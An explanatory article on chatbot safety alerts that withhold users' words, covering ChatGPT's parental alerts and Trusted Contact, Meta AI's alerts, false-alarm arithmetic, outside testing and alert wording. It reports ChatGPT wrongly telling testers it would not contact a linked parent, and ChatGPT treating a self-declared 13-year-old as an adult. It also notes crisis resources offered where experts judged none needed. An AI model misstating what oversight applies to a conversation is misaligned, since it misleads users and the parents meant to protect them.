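# Safety alerts that withhold what the user said

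## What a content-free alert is

A content-free alert is a notice that a person's conversation with a chatbot suggests a danger, such as suicide or violence. It includes none of the words the person wrote, and at most names the kind of danger and how serious it seems. The company that runs the chatbot sends it to someone who might help or intervene: a parent, a friend, an employer, another business or a public authority. In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI announced such alerts for the parents of teenagers who use its chatbot, ChatGPT. It extended them in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) to a friend or relative whom an adult user has chosen.

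### One alert from start to finish

Suppose a fifteen-year-old has linked her ChatGPT account to her mother's. OpenAI's help page for families, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, describes what would happen to her messages.

One evening she writes that she has been thinking about hurting herself. Software scans the message. The software is typically a classifier, a program that reads text and assigns it to a category, usually with a score. Her message scores above the self-harm threshold, the score past which the classifier raises a safety flag, so it is flagged before any person has read what she wrote. The flag records that an automated system judged her message to suggest a danger. It includes a category (self-harm) and may include a severity, meaning how serious the danger seems.

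Next, one of OpenAI's trained reviewers reads the flagged messages to decide whether the concern is serious. OpenAI is the provider here, the company that runs the AI model and raises the flag. The reviewer thinks the concern is serious, so the mother, who is the recipient, gets an email, text message or phone notification. It briefly describes the type of concern and, where available, links to sources of support. It contains nothing her daughter wrote, and OpenAI's support staff cannot give her the conversation if she asks for it. OpenAI advises her to ask her daughter about her immediate safety, listen without judgment, and call the emergency services if anyone is in immediate danger.

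So the mother goes upstairs and asks. Her daughter may be in trouble, or she may have been drafting a short story, which would make the alert a false alarm, meaning one about someone who is not in the danger named. A missed case is someone who is in danger but is not flagged, such as a classmate who writes about it too indirectly for the software to notice. OpenAI acknowledges that it will sometimes alert parents when there is no real danger, and it warns on its help page that the notices may miss some concerns.

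The share of alerts that are correct is called their positive predictive value. It depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all users who are in the danger concerned. When the base rate is tiny, even a classifier that seldom errs can produce more false alarms than correct alerts, because almost all users are safe. Human review should remove some of these false alarms before anyone is notified, but the mother cannot tell from her message whether it is a false alarm that the reviewers missed.

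### How much an alert can disclose

The mother's message could have contained less, or much more. There are six levels of detail, each adding something to the one before.

| Level | What the mother would receive | What it adds for her |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | A notice that something on her daughter's account raised a safety concern | A reason to ask how her daughter is |
| Category | The same notice with the word "self-harm" | She can find the right helpline before they talk |
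| Severity | A rating, such as "serious" | She can decide whether to leave work now or wait until evening |
| Summary | A sentence or two in the provider's words: her daughter wrote about hurting herself after a quarrel with friends | She knows what to ask about |
| Excerpt | The few sentences that set off the flag, as her daughter wrote them | She can see whether the software misread a joke or a line of fiction |
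| Full transcript | The whole conversation, with everything else her daughter mentioned | She can judge those sentences in context |

A content-free alert stops at severity. A summary may quote nothing, but it still passes on what the girl said.

In practice the levels overlap slightly. ChatGPT's notice to parents gives a category, but because reviewers forward only self-harm concerns they think are serious, the mother can also infer something about severity from receiving it. According to *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), reviewers at Meta, which owns Instagram, check every flagged chat, but the company alerts the parent even when the teenager's intent is ambiguous, so a parent can infer less about severity from receiving that alert.

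In *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues (2026) showed 24 parents simulated exchanges between a child and a chatbot and asked how they would want to be told about them. Twenty wanted alerts about flagged activity, 13 wanted full transcripts and 8 wanted summaries. The counts overlap because parents often saw transcripts and summaries as a supplement to alerts.

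In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) found a different preference about transcripts. They interviewed parents and experts in developmental psychology about real conversations between young people and AI characters, and both groups preferred alerts with context and advice to raw transcripts. Participants suggested an overview of what the chat was about, a risk level, and a count of how often the problem had come up. The children's ages probably explain much of the difference. Some of the parents Driscoll and colleagues interviewed had children as young as six, and parents of older children mentioned transcripts less often. Yu and colleagues recruited parents of 13- to 21-year-olds. Both samples are small. For teenagers, at least, what these parents describe is roughly a summary, which is one step more detailed than a content-free alert.

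### Hidden from whom

A company that promises to keep conversations private may mean any of three things, and they protect against different people.

In the example, OpenAI hides the girl's messages from her mother but not from its own reviewers, who have to read them before the alert can go out. Most current alert systems work this way. They offer privacy from family, friends or an employer, but a user who reads that the company will not share her chats could easily think that nobody will see them.

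Hiding messages from the provider's own staff is harder, because they are the people who check the flags. Altman (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that the company was developing features to keep data private even from its employees, with exceptions that let people review the most critical risks. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a version for business customers called Private Safety Processing. It runs automated checks on the customer's messages, which are kept in encrypted storage that the customer controls. The customer receives the full alert and can read the evidence, while OpenAI's staff see only the alert's category and severity unless the customer chooses to share more. The content-free version therefore goes to the provider, which is the reverse of the family arrangement. OpenAI was still testing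 the system with early customers when it published the preview.

Deletion is a separate matter, since a company can hide messages it keeps and can read messages it will soon erase. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, describes its rules in *How long do you store my data?* When a consumer deletes a conversation, it disappears from the chat history at once and from the company's storage systems within 30 days. If automated systems have flagged the conversation as a breach of the usage policy, however, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. The company could therefore hold the scores for five years after erasing the text, and if someone disputed the flag during that time, it would have no text to check the scores against.

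### Who receives an alert, and what they can do

A mother who receives an alert can talk to her daughter, take her to a doctor or call an ambulance. She can also read the conversation on her daughter's phone, which no wording of the alert will prevent, or ban the chatbot. Parents often respond to unwelcome discoveries with a ban. In *What Parents Can See* (2026), a study of Reddit posts by parents and teenagers, parents typically blocked or deleted an app after finding out about it.

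A chosen contact has no such authority. Under OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, an adult user names one other adult in advance, who must accept the role. That person can phone, visit or help find professional support. Before any reviewer reads the conversation, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, so the user has time to get in touch first.

An employer could respond to the same alert about an employee by offering support or by opening a disciplinary case, and the employee cannot know in advance which. OpenAI does not offer trusted contacts in the shared workspaces it sells to businesses and schools.

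Other business customers are operators, companies that build their own products on a provider's model. Unusually, they may already have the conversation that triggered an alert. OpenAI's technical documentation page *Retrieve a safety alert* lists what such an alert contains: a category, a time, the model, a reference number for the request, and a "reason" that only restates the category as a phrase. These alerts concern what an AI system did, such as reaching data it perhaps should not have, not a user's distress. An operator that keeps its own records can use the reference number to look up the request and read what happened. OpenAI also asks operators to attach a scrambled identifier to each person's requests. This lets OpenAI block one user without learning a name, while the operator can match the identifier to an account.

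Of those on the list, only public authorities can send police or ambulance crews to a person's home or have child-protection officers investigate a family. In one year, Meta made more than 19,000 referrals to emergency services over posts that suggested a credible risk of suicide, so that first responders could check on the people. When it announced its alerts to parents, Meta was building the ability to make such referrals from conversations with its chatbot. A provider may report to an authority by choice or because of mandatory reporting, a legal duty to tell an authority about a suspected danger or crime.

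### The case for withholding the words, and the case against

The need for some kind of alert is fairly easy to show. Driscoll and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 64% of parents did not know their teenager had used generative AI, and *What Parents Can See* concludes that parents manage the use they can see, which is not the most common use. Neither finding shows how much an alert should contain.

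Privacy is the first reason to leave out the user's words. Altman compares conversations with AI to those with a doctor or a lawyer, which society protects because people need to speak freely in them. He also says that OpenAI puts safety ahead of privacy for teenagers. A content-free alert is a compromise between the two, since the parent learns of the danger but not what the girl said. A conversation about self-harm may also touch on her sexuality, a friend's secrets or her mother's drinking. If someone at home is causing her distress, a transcript could show that person her complaints about them.

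The other reason is that people may stop talking if they expect someone else to read what they say. Several of the experts Yu and colleagues interviewed thought so, and one said that no young person would willingly use a service that logged every conversation for parents. The fear is plausible, but the evidence is thin, because the study interviewed only 13 experts and did not ask teenagers about it. Withholding the words also doesn't fully solve the problem. A teenager who knows that mentioning suicide may alert her parents has a reason to keep quiet, even if the alert omits what she said. One expert thought automatic alerts could by themselves damage trust, and others wanted to involve parents only in a crisis, partly because some parents would overreact.

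The mother, however, cannot judge whether the alert is right. OpenAI has a reviewer read the conversation on her behalf, but the reviewer has never met her daughter and may not know that she is writing a play about a suicide for school. The mother might know that, and would recognise the lines if she saw them. A parent in the study by Driscoll and colleagues wanted the full interaction because it would show more of what the child was thinking. The experts in the other study would also have found a single notice hard to use, since they judged risk by whether a theme recurred or grew over time.

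Errors are also harder to correct when nobody can identify their cause. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a programmer describes appealing a misuse warning. The reply did not identify the prompt that had triggered the warning or the rule it had supposedly broken. This is one person's account of a different kind of notice, but the programmer had written all the prompts and still could not work out what had gone wrong. A parent or employer who receives a content-free alert has even less information, because someone else wrote the prompts.

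How much this matters depends on what the recipient does next. A mother needs very little proof to ask her daughter how she is, and a false alarm may lead to no more than an awkward evening. An employer needs much more evidence to suspend someone than the category and severity given in a content-free alert.

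## How a flag is raised, checked and sent, and how often it goes wrong

By autumn 2026, ChatGPT's alerts to parents, its Trusted Contact feature and Meta's alerts for parents of teenagers who use its chatbot, Meta AI, were all running. They work in much the same way, but they differ in which dangers lead to an alert, how sure the reviewer must be and how quickly the notice should arrive.

### From enrolment to alert

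| | ChatGPT alerts to parents | Trusted Contact | Meta AI alerts to parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must enrol | A parent and a teenager link accounts; either can invite, and the other must accept | An adult names one other adult, who must accept within a week | A parent must be using Instagram's supervision tools |
| What triggers an alert | A serious self-harm concern, signs of disordered eating, or a ban for violence | Talk of suicide that suggests serious danger | Talk of suicide or self-harm, including subtle references |
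| Who checks | Specially trained reviewers; violence cases may follow another process | A small team of specially trained reviewers | Reviewers read every flagged chat |
| Target time | Under an hour, once the link is active | Review in under an hour | None in Meta's announcement |
| Doubtful cases | OpenAI prefers a false alarm to silence | Reviewers send a notice if the conversation "may" show a serious concern | Meta alerts the parent |

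Many teenagers are not enrolled in alerts. ChatGPT turns alerts on by default when a parent and teenager link their accounts. Either can unlink them at any time, and OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does. A teenager with no linked parent gets ChatGPT's other protections for minors but no alerts.

A teenager can also avoid the teen version by giving a false age. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested this for *ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment published by its Youth AI Safety Institute in October 2026. Over seven days, testers ran about 1,000 prompts on several accounts registered with an age of 19, and talked about middle-school homework, locker combinations and starting puberty. ChatGPT acknowledged that the user was 13 but never moved an account into the teen version.

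The alerts cover a short list of dangers, which OpenAI has expanded. When they launched in September 2025, they covered only self-harm. In July 2026 OpenAI began telling parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity, and specified that fiction, gaming, political discussion and general anger should not lead to a notice. It added disordered eating in September. It is now gradually introducing notices for when ChatGPT ends a conversation or temporarily suspends an account over a serious concern about violence.

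A parent who doesn't know which topics trigger alerts could easily misread the lack of one. Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, had testers hold conversations on a child's account in seven areas while watching the linked parent's inbox. Physical harm produced the most alerts. Pornography and health questions produced some, and privacy, fraud, hate speech and malware produced none. The researchers regard the last four as a gap in coverage, but OpenAI had announced alerts only for self-harm when they ran the test, so the lack of alerts was probably due more to policy than to a malfunction. The alerts about pornography are harder to explain, because OpenAI hadn't announced alerts for that topic either.

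Reviewers then decide how much evidence is enough. OpenAI and Meta may start from different standards, though in doubtful cases both would rather alert a parent needlessly than stay silent. According to OpenAI's August 2026 help page, *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, its reviewers look for signs of acute distress. Meta requires only a clear reference to self-harm, which can be subtle. The same sad, unclear sentence could therefore set off an alert from Meta but not from ChatGPT.

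Meta also describes its manual check as something it does while it improves its detection, which leaves open whether the check is permanent. OpenAI has made a firmer commitment for Trusted Contact, promising that a trained person will review every notice before it goes out. According to OpenAI, these reviewers see only what the software has flagged, so they can stop a false alarm but cannot catch a case the software missed.

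For Trusted Contact, OpenAI says it strives to finish the review within an hour. In Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), a company representative promised that parents with linked accounts would be sent alerts in less than an hour. Neither statement makes clear when the hour begins. If it begins when the classifier raises a flag, and the classifier does so only after a pattern builds up over many messages, OpenAI could meet its target even if a parent hears about a crisis long after the first worrying message.

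Google appears to be preparing something similar for its chatbot, Gemini. Schenck (2026), in *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm*, found unreleased text in Google's Android app that would tell a child that a parent will be notified if Gemini detects chats about self-harm. The text covers only the child's side, and Google may never release the feature. Telling the child beforehand is more open, though Schenck too worries that it could discourage teenagers from speaking up. ChatGPT, by contrast, wrongly told the institute's testers in September 2026 that it would not contact parents, even though they were using a 16-year-old's account linked to a parent.

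### How many alerts are correct

Error rates for these systems are hard to find. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that OpenAI had published no safety data on individual features that parents or outside evaluators could use to check the claims it made at launch. Hypothetical rates can still show how the errors arise.

Suppose 1,500 of 1,000,000 users are in danger, and the classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

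- Correct flags: 90% of 1,500 is 1,350.
- False flags: 1% of the other 998,500 is 9,985.
- Positive predictive value: 1,350 ÷ (1,350 + 9,985) is about 12%.

About seven in eight flags are wrong, because the 1% error rate applies to a group more than 600 times as large as the group in danger.

Now suppose reviewers pass 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones. They send 1,215 correct alerts and about 499 false ones, so about 71% of alerts are correct. Nobody receives an alert about 285 of the 1,500 people in danger, because the classifier never flagged 150 of them and the reviewers wrongly dismissed the flags for another 135.

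Before any check, the odds that a given user is in danger are about 1 to 666. The classifier is 90 times as likely to flag someone in danger as someone who is safe (90% against 1%), so the odds for a flagged user are about 1 to 7.4. Reviewers are 18 times as likely to pass a correct flag as a false one (90% against 5%), which raises the odds to about 2.4 to 1, meaning that 71% of alerts are correct. If a company sent every flag to a parent without human review, that share would fall to 12%.

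The figure of 1,500 in a million matches the estimate in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that around 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users by September 2026, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute, so the same rate would mean about 1.5 million people a week.

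But the estimate is only a rough guide to the base rate that matters for parents. It dates from October 2025 and isn't specific to teenagers. It is also based on what people wrote, so it will include some who were not in danger and miss others who were but never mentioned it. OpenAI cautions that with events this rare, small differences in measurement can change the result considerably.

With the same invented classifier and reviewers, about 45% of alerts would be correct at a base rate of 0.05%, and about 89% at a base rate of 0.5%. The uncertainty about the base rate matters because a parent would have reason to treat an alert quite differently in those two cases.

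A 1% error rate per user is also harder to achieve than it sounds, because someone who sends 100 messages a week gives the classifier 100 chances to make a mistake. If its mistakes were independent, misreading about one safe message in 10,000 would be enough to flag 1% of such users by the end of the week. In the example, 499 false alerts a week would come to about 26,000 in a year. If every user had a recipient and each false alert concerned a different user, about one user in 40 would be the subject of a false alert that year.

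Limited enrolment reduces all these numbers, including the number of useful alerts. Suppose that only one user in ten has a linked parent or contact, and that those users are in danger as often as everyone else. Then only 150 of the 1,500 people in danger could trigger an alert, and about 122 would. Of the other 1,378, 1,350 would have no linked parent or contact, and the classifier or reviewers would have missed about 28.

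My calculation assumes that reviewers are right most of the time, which is its least certain part. On a related task, OpenAI reported that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether ChatGPT's replies about mental health and suicide were acceptable. It is probably no easier to judge from a few messages whether a teenager you can't see is in danger.

### What moving the threshold does

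A company can catch more people by lowering the threshold, but it will also flag more safe users. The table compares three thresholds. The middle row is the example above, and the rates in the other two rows are also invented. In all three rows, reviewers pass 90% of correct flags and 5% of false ones.

| Threshold | In danger, flagged | Safe, flagged | Flags to review | Alerts sent | Alerts that are correct | People missed |
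|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 3% | 31,425 | 2,821 | 47% | 177 |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 11,335 | 1,714 | 71% | 285 |
| High | 70% | 0.2% | 3,047 | 1,045 | 90% | 555 |

Lowering the threshold from middle to low reaches 108 more people in danger but sends about 1,000 more false alerts, or roughly nine for each additional person found. Raising it from middle to high prevents about 400 false alerts but misses 270 people whom someone would otherwise have checked on. Whether finding one teenager in time justifies nine false alerts is a moral judgment. I think many people would accept that ratio for alerts to parents, where a false alert means an awkward evening. They might not accept it if each false alert went to an employer or sent police to the person's home.

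The low threshold also nearly triples the number of conversations reviewers must read. The table assumes that they stay equally accurate, but to meet a one-hour target the team would need more staff or would have to read faster. Many of the additional flags would be plainly harmless and quick to dismiss. The additional people in danger would be those who had written about it least directly, and a reviewer is also more likely to dismiss their conversations.

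In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published a month before the parental alerts began, OpenAI acknowledged that its filters had sometimes let through content they should have blocked, usually because a classifier underestimated how severe it was. The company was tuning the thresholds in response. Those filters blocked content without notifying anyone, so a wrong decision did less harm than a false alert to a parent would.

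### Common Sense Media's test

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested how much a teenager has to write before a parent receives an alert. The tests took place before and after 18 August 2026, when OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features and safeguards for users aged 13 to 17.

For one part of the test, they created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent's account before any conversation began. They divided the accounts among four invented teenagers: a 14-year-old who asks for a plan to end her life, a 13-year-old who wants to injure herself more seriously, a 17-year-old who is restricting her food and has fainted, and a 16-year-old who purges and hides it from her family. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to 45 minutes, and two of the characters also had an hour-long version. Every conversation contained explicit disclosures,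 often within the first few exchanges, but no parent account received an alert.

In the other part, testers used accounts to run a large set of mental-health prompts over several weeks. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance which prompts warranted a crisis resource, such as a helpline number or a referral to a professional.

In July and August, testers sent 990 prompts from an account registered to a 13-year-old. The psychiatrists had judged that 541 of them warranted a resource. The linked parent received two alerts, both about suicide or self-harm, one three hours after the first crisis-level disclosure and the other three days after it. After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from a separate 13-year-old's account, including 251 that warranted a resource. The parent again received two alerts, one about suicide or self-harm and one about disordered eating, each within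 an hour of testing on that topic. ChatGPT did not repeat either alert as conversations on those topics continued.

The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend more on a history of worrying conversations than on how serious any one disclosure is. A teenager who had used ChatGPT for months for homework and then mentioned suicide for the first time might get no more protection than a brand-new user. The institute found that on some AI mental-health apps made for teenagers, a first explicit disclosure led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes.

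OpenAI has a way to carry information from one conversation to another. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about earlier signs of danger and that the company keeps for a limited time. They help ChatGPT respond more carefully when danger becomes clear only gradually. They make the institute's explanation plausible but do not confirm it, because the announcement does not mention using them to decide when to alert a parent.

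Payment may also explain the difference, since all four alerts came from paid accounts and the accounts that produced none were free. The institute dates the self-harm alert on the second long-running account to 28 August, three days after that round of testing began. Unless testers had used the account earlier, it cannot have had weeks of history by then.

Message volume might also explain some of the difference. Suppose each serious message independently had a two in 541 chance of leading to an alert, the rate for the first long-running account. If twelve new accounts had sent 30 serious messages each, there would still be about a one in four chance that none of them led to an alert. At the second account's rate, two in 251, that chance falls to about 6%. If this explanation is right, parents would rarely be alerted to a single explicit disclosure, whether or not the account has a history.

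### OpenAI's reply, and what the test can show

OpenAI responded that a parent's and a teenager's accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts can be sent. Its representative told Tech Times UK that the delay comes from identity checks on the parent, which keep the company from connecting a teenager to the wrong adult, and that linking is often much faster. The delay applies only when the accounts are first linked.

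The explanation is reasonable and could apply to many of the accounts that produced no alert, since the longest conversation lasted an hour. But the testers could hardly have planned for the delay, because OpenAI's August help page did not mention it. The company updated its guidance only after seeing the institute's draft, and now warns that it may take "up to a few hours" before alerts can be sent.

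The institute checked its accounts again and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for more. It stood by its conclusion but did not say how many were in each group, which affects how strong the result is. If a dozen accounts had all been ready to send alerts and none did, the result would still be compatible with a system that alerts parents in up to 22% of such cases, because at that rate twelve accounts in a row would send no alert about one time in twenty. If only five had been ready, the same reasoning allows a rate of up to 45%. Either rate would be poor for conversations this explicit, but five accounts would be much weaker evidence than twelve.

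According to Tech Times UK, OpenAI also objected that much of the testing took place before its family controls had fully launched. This matters little for self-harm, since those alerts had been running since September 2025. It matters more for eating disorders, since those alerts went live on 10 September 2026. Nothing written about purging or food restriction before that date, including in any of the new-account conversations, could have triggered one.

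Dividing the later account's two alerts by its 251 prompts does not give a meaningful detection rate, though the result is 0.8%. An alert concerns a person or an episode. A system that alerted the mother 251 times would be unusable, and a single notice may be the right response to dozens of messages about the same crisis.

The psychiatrists chose the 251 prompts for a different test, because a good reply to each would point the teenager to help. The prompts covered many conditions, including psychosis, mania and substance use, for which OpenAI had not offered alerts. A prompt can warrant a helpline number without showing the acute distress that OpenAI's reviewers look for. All 251 prompts also came from one account, so they are closer to a single observation than to 251 independent ones.

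To measure a detection rate, testers would need many separate accounts, linked well in advance, each with one realistic crisis of a kind the alerts cover. They would then count how many parents received an alert within the hour. To measure how often false alarms get through, they would also need accounts on which nobody was in danger, such as one belonging to a student writing a play about suicide. The institute's test of alerts was designed to find missed cases and could not measure false alarms. A company can do part of this itself by sampling conversations its classifier did not flag.

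Even a better outside test could not show where an alert had failed, and each possible failure would need a different remedy. When a parent receives no alert, the classifier may have missed the danger, or a reviewer may have read the conversation and dismissed it. Ersoz and colleagues add that a policy may exclude the topic, or that the email may not have arrived.

The institute lists further limits. The two rounds ran one after the other, so any difference between them could come from a change OpenAI made to the underlying model rather than from the launch. All the accounts were based in the San Francisco Bay Area. The institute also did not calculate how often its raters agreed. I would not use the results to estimate how often ChatGPT's alerts fail, but they are good evidence that a parent with a newly linked account should not take the lack of an alert as reassurance.

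### Whether safety systems notice what a child discloses

ChatGPT often seems to detect danger, at least on suicide and self-harm. When the institute's testers ran prompts on this topic that warranted a crisis resource, 88% of its replies offered one, both before and after the launch. So the shortage of alerts is probably not because the messages were too subtle for a machine to interpret. Offering a helpline by mistake does little harm, and ChatGPT pointed to a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about attention-deficit disorder that the experts thought needed none. Alerting a parent by mistake can do more harm, so a company has reason to set a higher threshold for it.

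The situation is worse for a child whom someone else is hurting. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, examined the published categories of 17 safety classifiers, benchmarks and policies. Of the 144 categories they could classify by what each one describes, 104 concern what a chatbot says and 25 concern what a user is trying to do. Only 15 concern the user's own situation or the effect on the user, and 10 of those are about harm from the AI system itself. None covers harm that another person is doing to the child. Several of the lists include "child abuse", but as content that a model must not produce.

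Egal and Taskin then wrote five short conversations based on research into how children disclose abuse. Children often do so indirectly, in the middle of something else. In one conversation, a child mentions violence at home while asking for help with homework. Egal and Taskin tried each conversation on six chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini. Across the 30 results, no chatbot asked the kind of open, non-leading question that specialists recommend after a partial disclosure. All six recognised the abuse when the child described it as happening to a named friend and asked how to keep it secret. They did much worse when the child mentioned her own experience in passing.

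Children also take back what they have said. When the child in one of the conversations did so, three of the chatbots still treated the disclosure as significant and three accepted that it was nothing. One of the institute's testers described hearing voices and going three days without sleep, then told ChatGPT that it had all been a joke and asked it to forget what they had said. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from its memory, but it also recommended talking to an adult.

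The study was small, with five conversations for each of six chatbots, and its two authors scored the 30 replies themselves, initially agreeing on 24. They looked at public definitions and chatbot replies, and did not test the private classifiers that OpenAI and Meta use for alerts. But the companies' own descriptions suggest the same gap. Both offer parents alerts about self-harm, and OpenAI adds disordered eating and certain actions over violence by the teenager. Neither lists abuse of the teenager as a reason for an alert.

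Existing tools would not easily fill this gap. In *Do You Feel Comfortable?*, Park, Afroogh and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers on conversations in which the harm was implicit. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Llama Guard 3, Meta's widely used safety classifier, scored 0.59, and the researchers' own method scored 0.67. Both were classifying whether the chatbot's reply was harmful, which is a different task from recognising that a child is in trouble, but the results show that these tools rely heavily on explicit wording.

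A classifier made for such disclosures would face a severe base-rate problem. Children complain all the time that a parent shouted at them, and Egal and Taskin expect that software sensitive enough to notice real abuse would flag thousands of these ordinary complaints. Even a correct flag might have no safe recipient. Each teenager on ChatGPT can link to only one parent or guardian at a time, and if that adult is the one hurting her, he would learn from the alert that she has begun to talk about it.

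## What the wording reveals and leaves out

A parent or chosen contact receives an alert that is only a few sentences long. It would help them decide how to respond if the alert stated the kind of danger, its severity, when the conversation took place, how sure the company is, whether a person has checked, and what to do next. Current alerts include only some of this information.

### Four notices side by side

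The Youth AI Safety Institute quotes the opening lines of the two emails its testers received after ChatGPT for Teens launched. The self-harm email begins "We recently detected a prompt from your child", names the child, and adds that the prompt "may be related to suicide or self-harm". The other says the child "recently used ChatGPT to discuss behaviors that may be associated with disordered eating".

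OpenAI has published a complete sample message for Trusted Contact. In it, the user "discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern". Meta describes its parent alert but does not give the wording, so the last column of the table relies on that description.

| | ChatGPT email on self-harm | ChatGPT email on eating | Trusted Contact sample | Meta AI alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
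| Category | Suicide or self-harm | Disordered eating | Suicide | Suicide or self-harm |
| Severity | None in the opening line | None in the opening line | "Serious", softened by "may" | Not described |
| Time | "Recently" | "Recently" | "Recently" | Not described |
| Certainty | "May be related" | "May be associated" | "May indicate", plus a warning about errors | Not described |
| Human check | Not in the opening line | Not in the opening line | Not mentioned | Not described |
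| Next step | Support resources, where available | Support resources, where available | Reach out; call emergency services if worried about immediate safety | Expert advice on how to raise the subject |

The word "may" means something different in each message. In the self-harm email, it leaves open whether the child wrote about self-harm at all. The Trusted Contact sample states as fact that suicide was discussed, and uses "may" only for whether the discussion points to danger. OpenAI's reviewers approve the self-harm email only after judging the concern serious, so its opening line understates the company's conclusion. A parent who takes "may be related" literally could dismiss the email as a keyword match.

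The same email mentions "a prompt", in the singular, although testers were sending hundreds of mental-health prompts from that account. A real parent would probably assume their child had made one passing remark. Instagram's search alert gives a better idea of the pattern because it tells parents that their teenager has repeatedly searched for information on suicide, according to CBS News' *Instagram to alert parents when teens search for info on suicide*.

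OpenAI states on its current help page that a safety notification does not include the conversation and that parents cannot read the conversation through the parental controls. An earlier version of the page was less definite, promising "only the information needed" to support the teenager's safety, which a reader could take to include a few lines of chat in an emergency. Some press coverage implies that an alert does give parents access to the conversation. Consumer Reports, for example, explains that linking accounts gives parents no access to the chat history "unless your child says something that triggers a safety notification". Meta also does not give parents access to the full conversation, according to *Meta Expands AI Safety Features to Help Protect Teens at Risk* (2026) by ConnectSafely, a child-safety group whose chief executive had urged Meta to adopt this approach.

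### What each gap costs

The missing time stamp is probably the most serious omission. Suppose a mother opens the self-harm email at seven on Thursday morning. If "recently" means last night, she should wake her daughter and perhaps keep her at home. If it means Monday, her daughter may since have seen a therapist and be feeling much better. Both are realistic, given the delays of three hours and three days in the institute's first round of testing. The institute concluded that parents would find it hard to act on a notification with no time stamp. ChatGPT also did not repeat its alerts as the conversations continued, so the mother can't assume the danger has passed if she receives no more alerts over the weekend.

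The alert email omits how severe the concern is, so a parent has to guess how quickly to act. The same opening line could refer to a girl who wrote that she sometimes thinks about cutting herself or to one who asked for a plan to end her life. Receiving the email at all suggests that the concern is serious, but only a parent who has read OpenAI's help page would know that.

Vague wording about certainty makes it hard to know how much weight to give an alert. In the previous section's worked example, 12% of raw flags were correct, against 71% of alerts that had passed human review, and "may" would be accurate for both. The Trusted Contact sample also includes a warning that OpenAI's systems can misinterpret a conversation and that the message may not reflect what the person is feeling "at this moment". That last phrase partly makes up for the missing time by reminding the contact that things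 may have changed.

However, the sample mentions only "our systems", not the trained reviewers who must approve every notice. A contact could easily conclude that software alone had triggered the alert, and take it less seriously than the process justifies.

The contact can recover some of the missing information by asking. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* suggests a gentle opening followed by plain questions, including whether the person is having thoughts about ending their life and whether they are thinking of hurting themselves "today or sometime soon". Honest answers would show whether the alert was right and how urgent the danger is. OpenAI adds that, according to research, asking people whether they are suicidal does not increase suicidal thoughts. One of its suggested openings, "You have not seemed like yourself lately", could sound false, because ChatGPT has already warned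 the user that it may notify the contact.

Asking works only if the person answers. If they don't, OpenAI advises the contact to try another way of reaching them, to consider involving someone else they trust, and to call the emergency services if the danger seems immediate. The contact must judge how immediate it is from a message that gives no time and uses the word "may".

### Meta's weekly list of topics

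Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask* describes a list that the company offers parents in addition to alerts. The list shows the topics a teenager has raised with Meta AI over the past seven days. There are 16 possible topics, from Academics to Writing, and the list shows at most ten at a time. Parents see neither the teenager's messages nor the chatbot's replies, and the teenager can see the same list.

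A topic can appear on the list without any sign of danger. It appears even when the chatbot declined to answer, according to Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI*. Because the list also covers ordinary questions, a parent can bring it up without implying that anything is wrong. Meta suggests looking at the list together and offers an opening question about what has been on the teenager's mind in a given area.

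The topics are broad, however. "Health and Well-being" covers physical health, emotional health, healthcare, and substance use and recovery. When a teenager raises any of these, Meta shows the parent the main topic and every possible sub-topic. Meta's launch announcement listed the categories as fitness, physical health and mental health, so a parent who had read only that would not expect substance use to be included.

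Information theory offers a way to measure how much such a label leaves open. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Suppose that, of all questions under this label, 40% concern physical health, 30% emotional health, 20% healthcare and 10% substance use. These shares are invented. To find the remaining uncertainty, called entropy, multiply each share by the base-2 logarithm of one divided by that share, then add the results:

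0.4 × 1.32 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 1.85 bits

A father who could ask only yes-or-no questions would need an average of 1.9 to find out which sub-topic his son had raised. He would do best to ask first about physical health, where the answer is yes 40% of the time, then about emotional health, and then about healthcare, stopping once he got a yes. No strategy could average fewer than 1.85 questions. The label therefore leaves him almost as unsure as he would be if all four sub-topics were equally common, when the uncertainty would be at its maximum of 2 bits.

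If the son asks about a sprained ankle one week and about mixing pills with alcohol the next, his father sees "Health and Well-being" both times, with the same four sub-topics beneath it. Meta's alerts cover only suicide and self-harm, so the question about pills might not trigger one.

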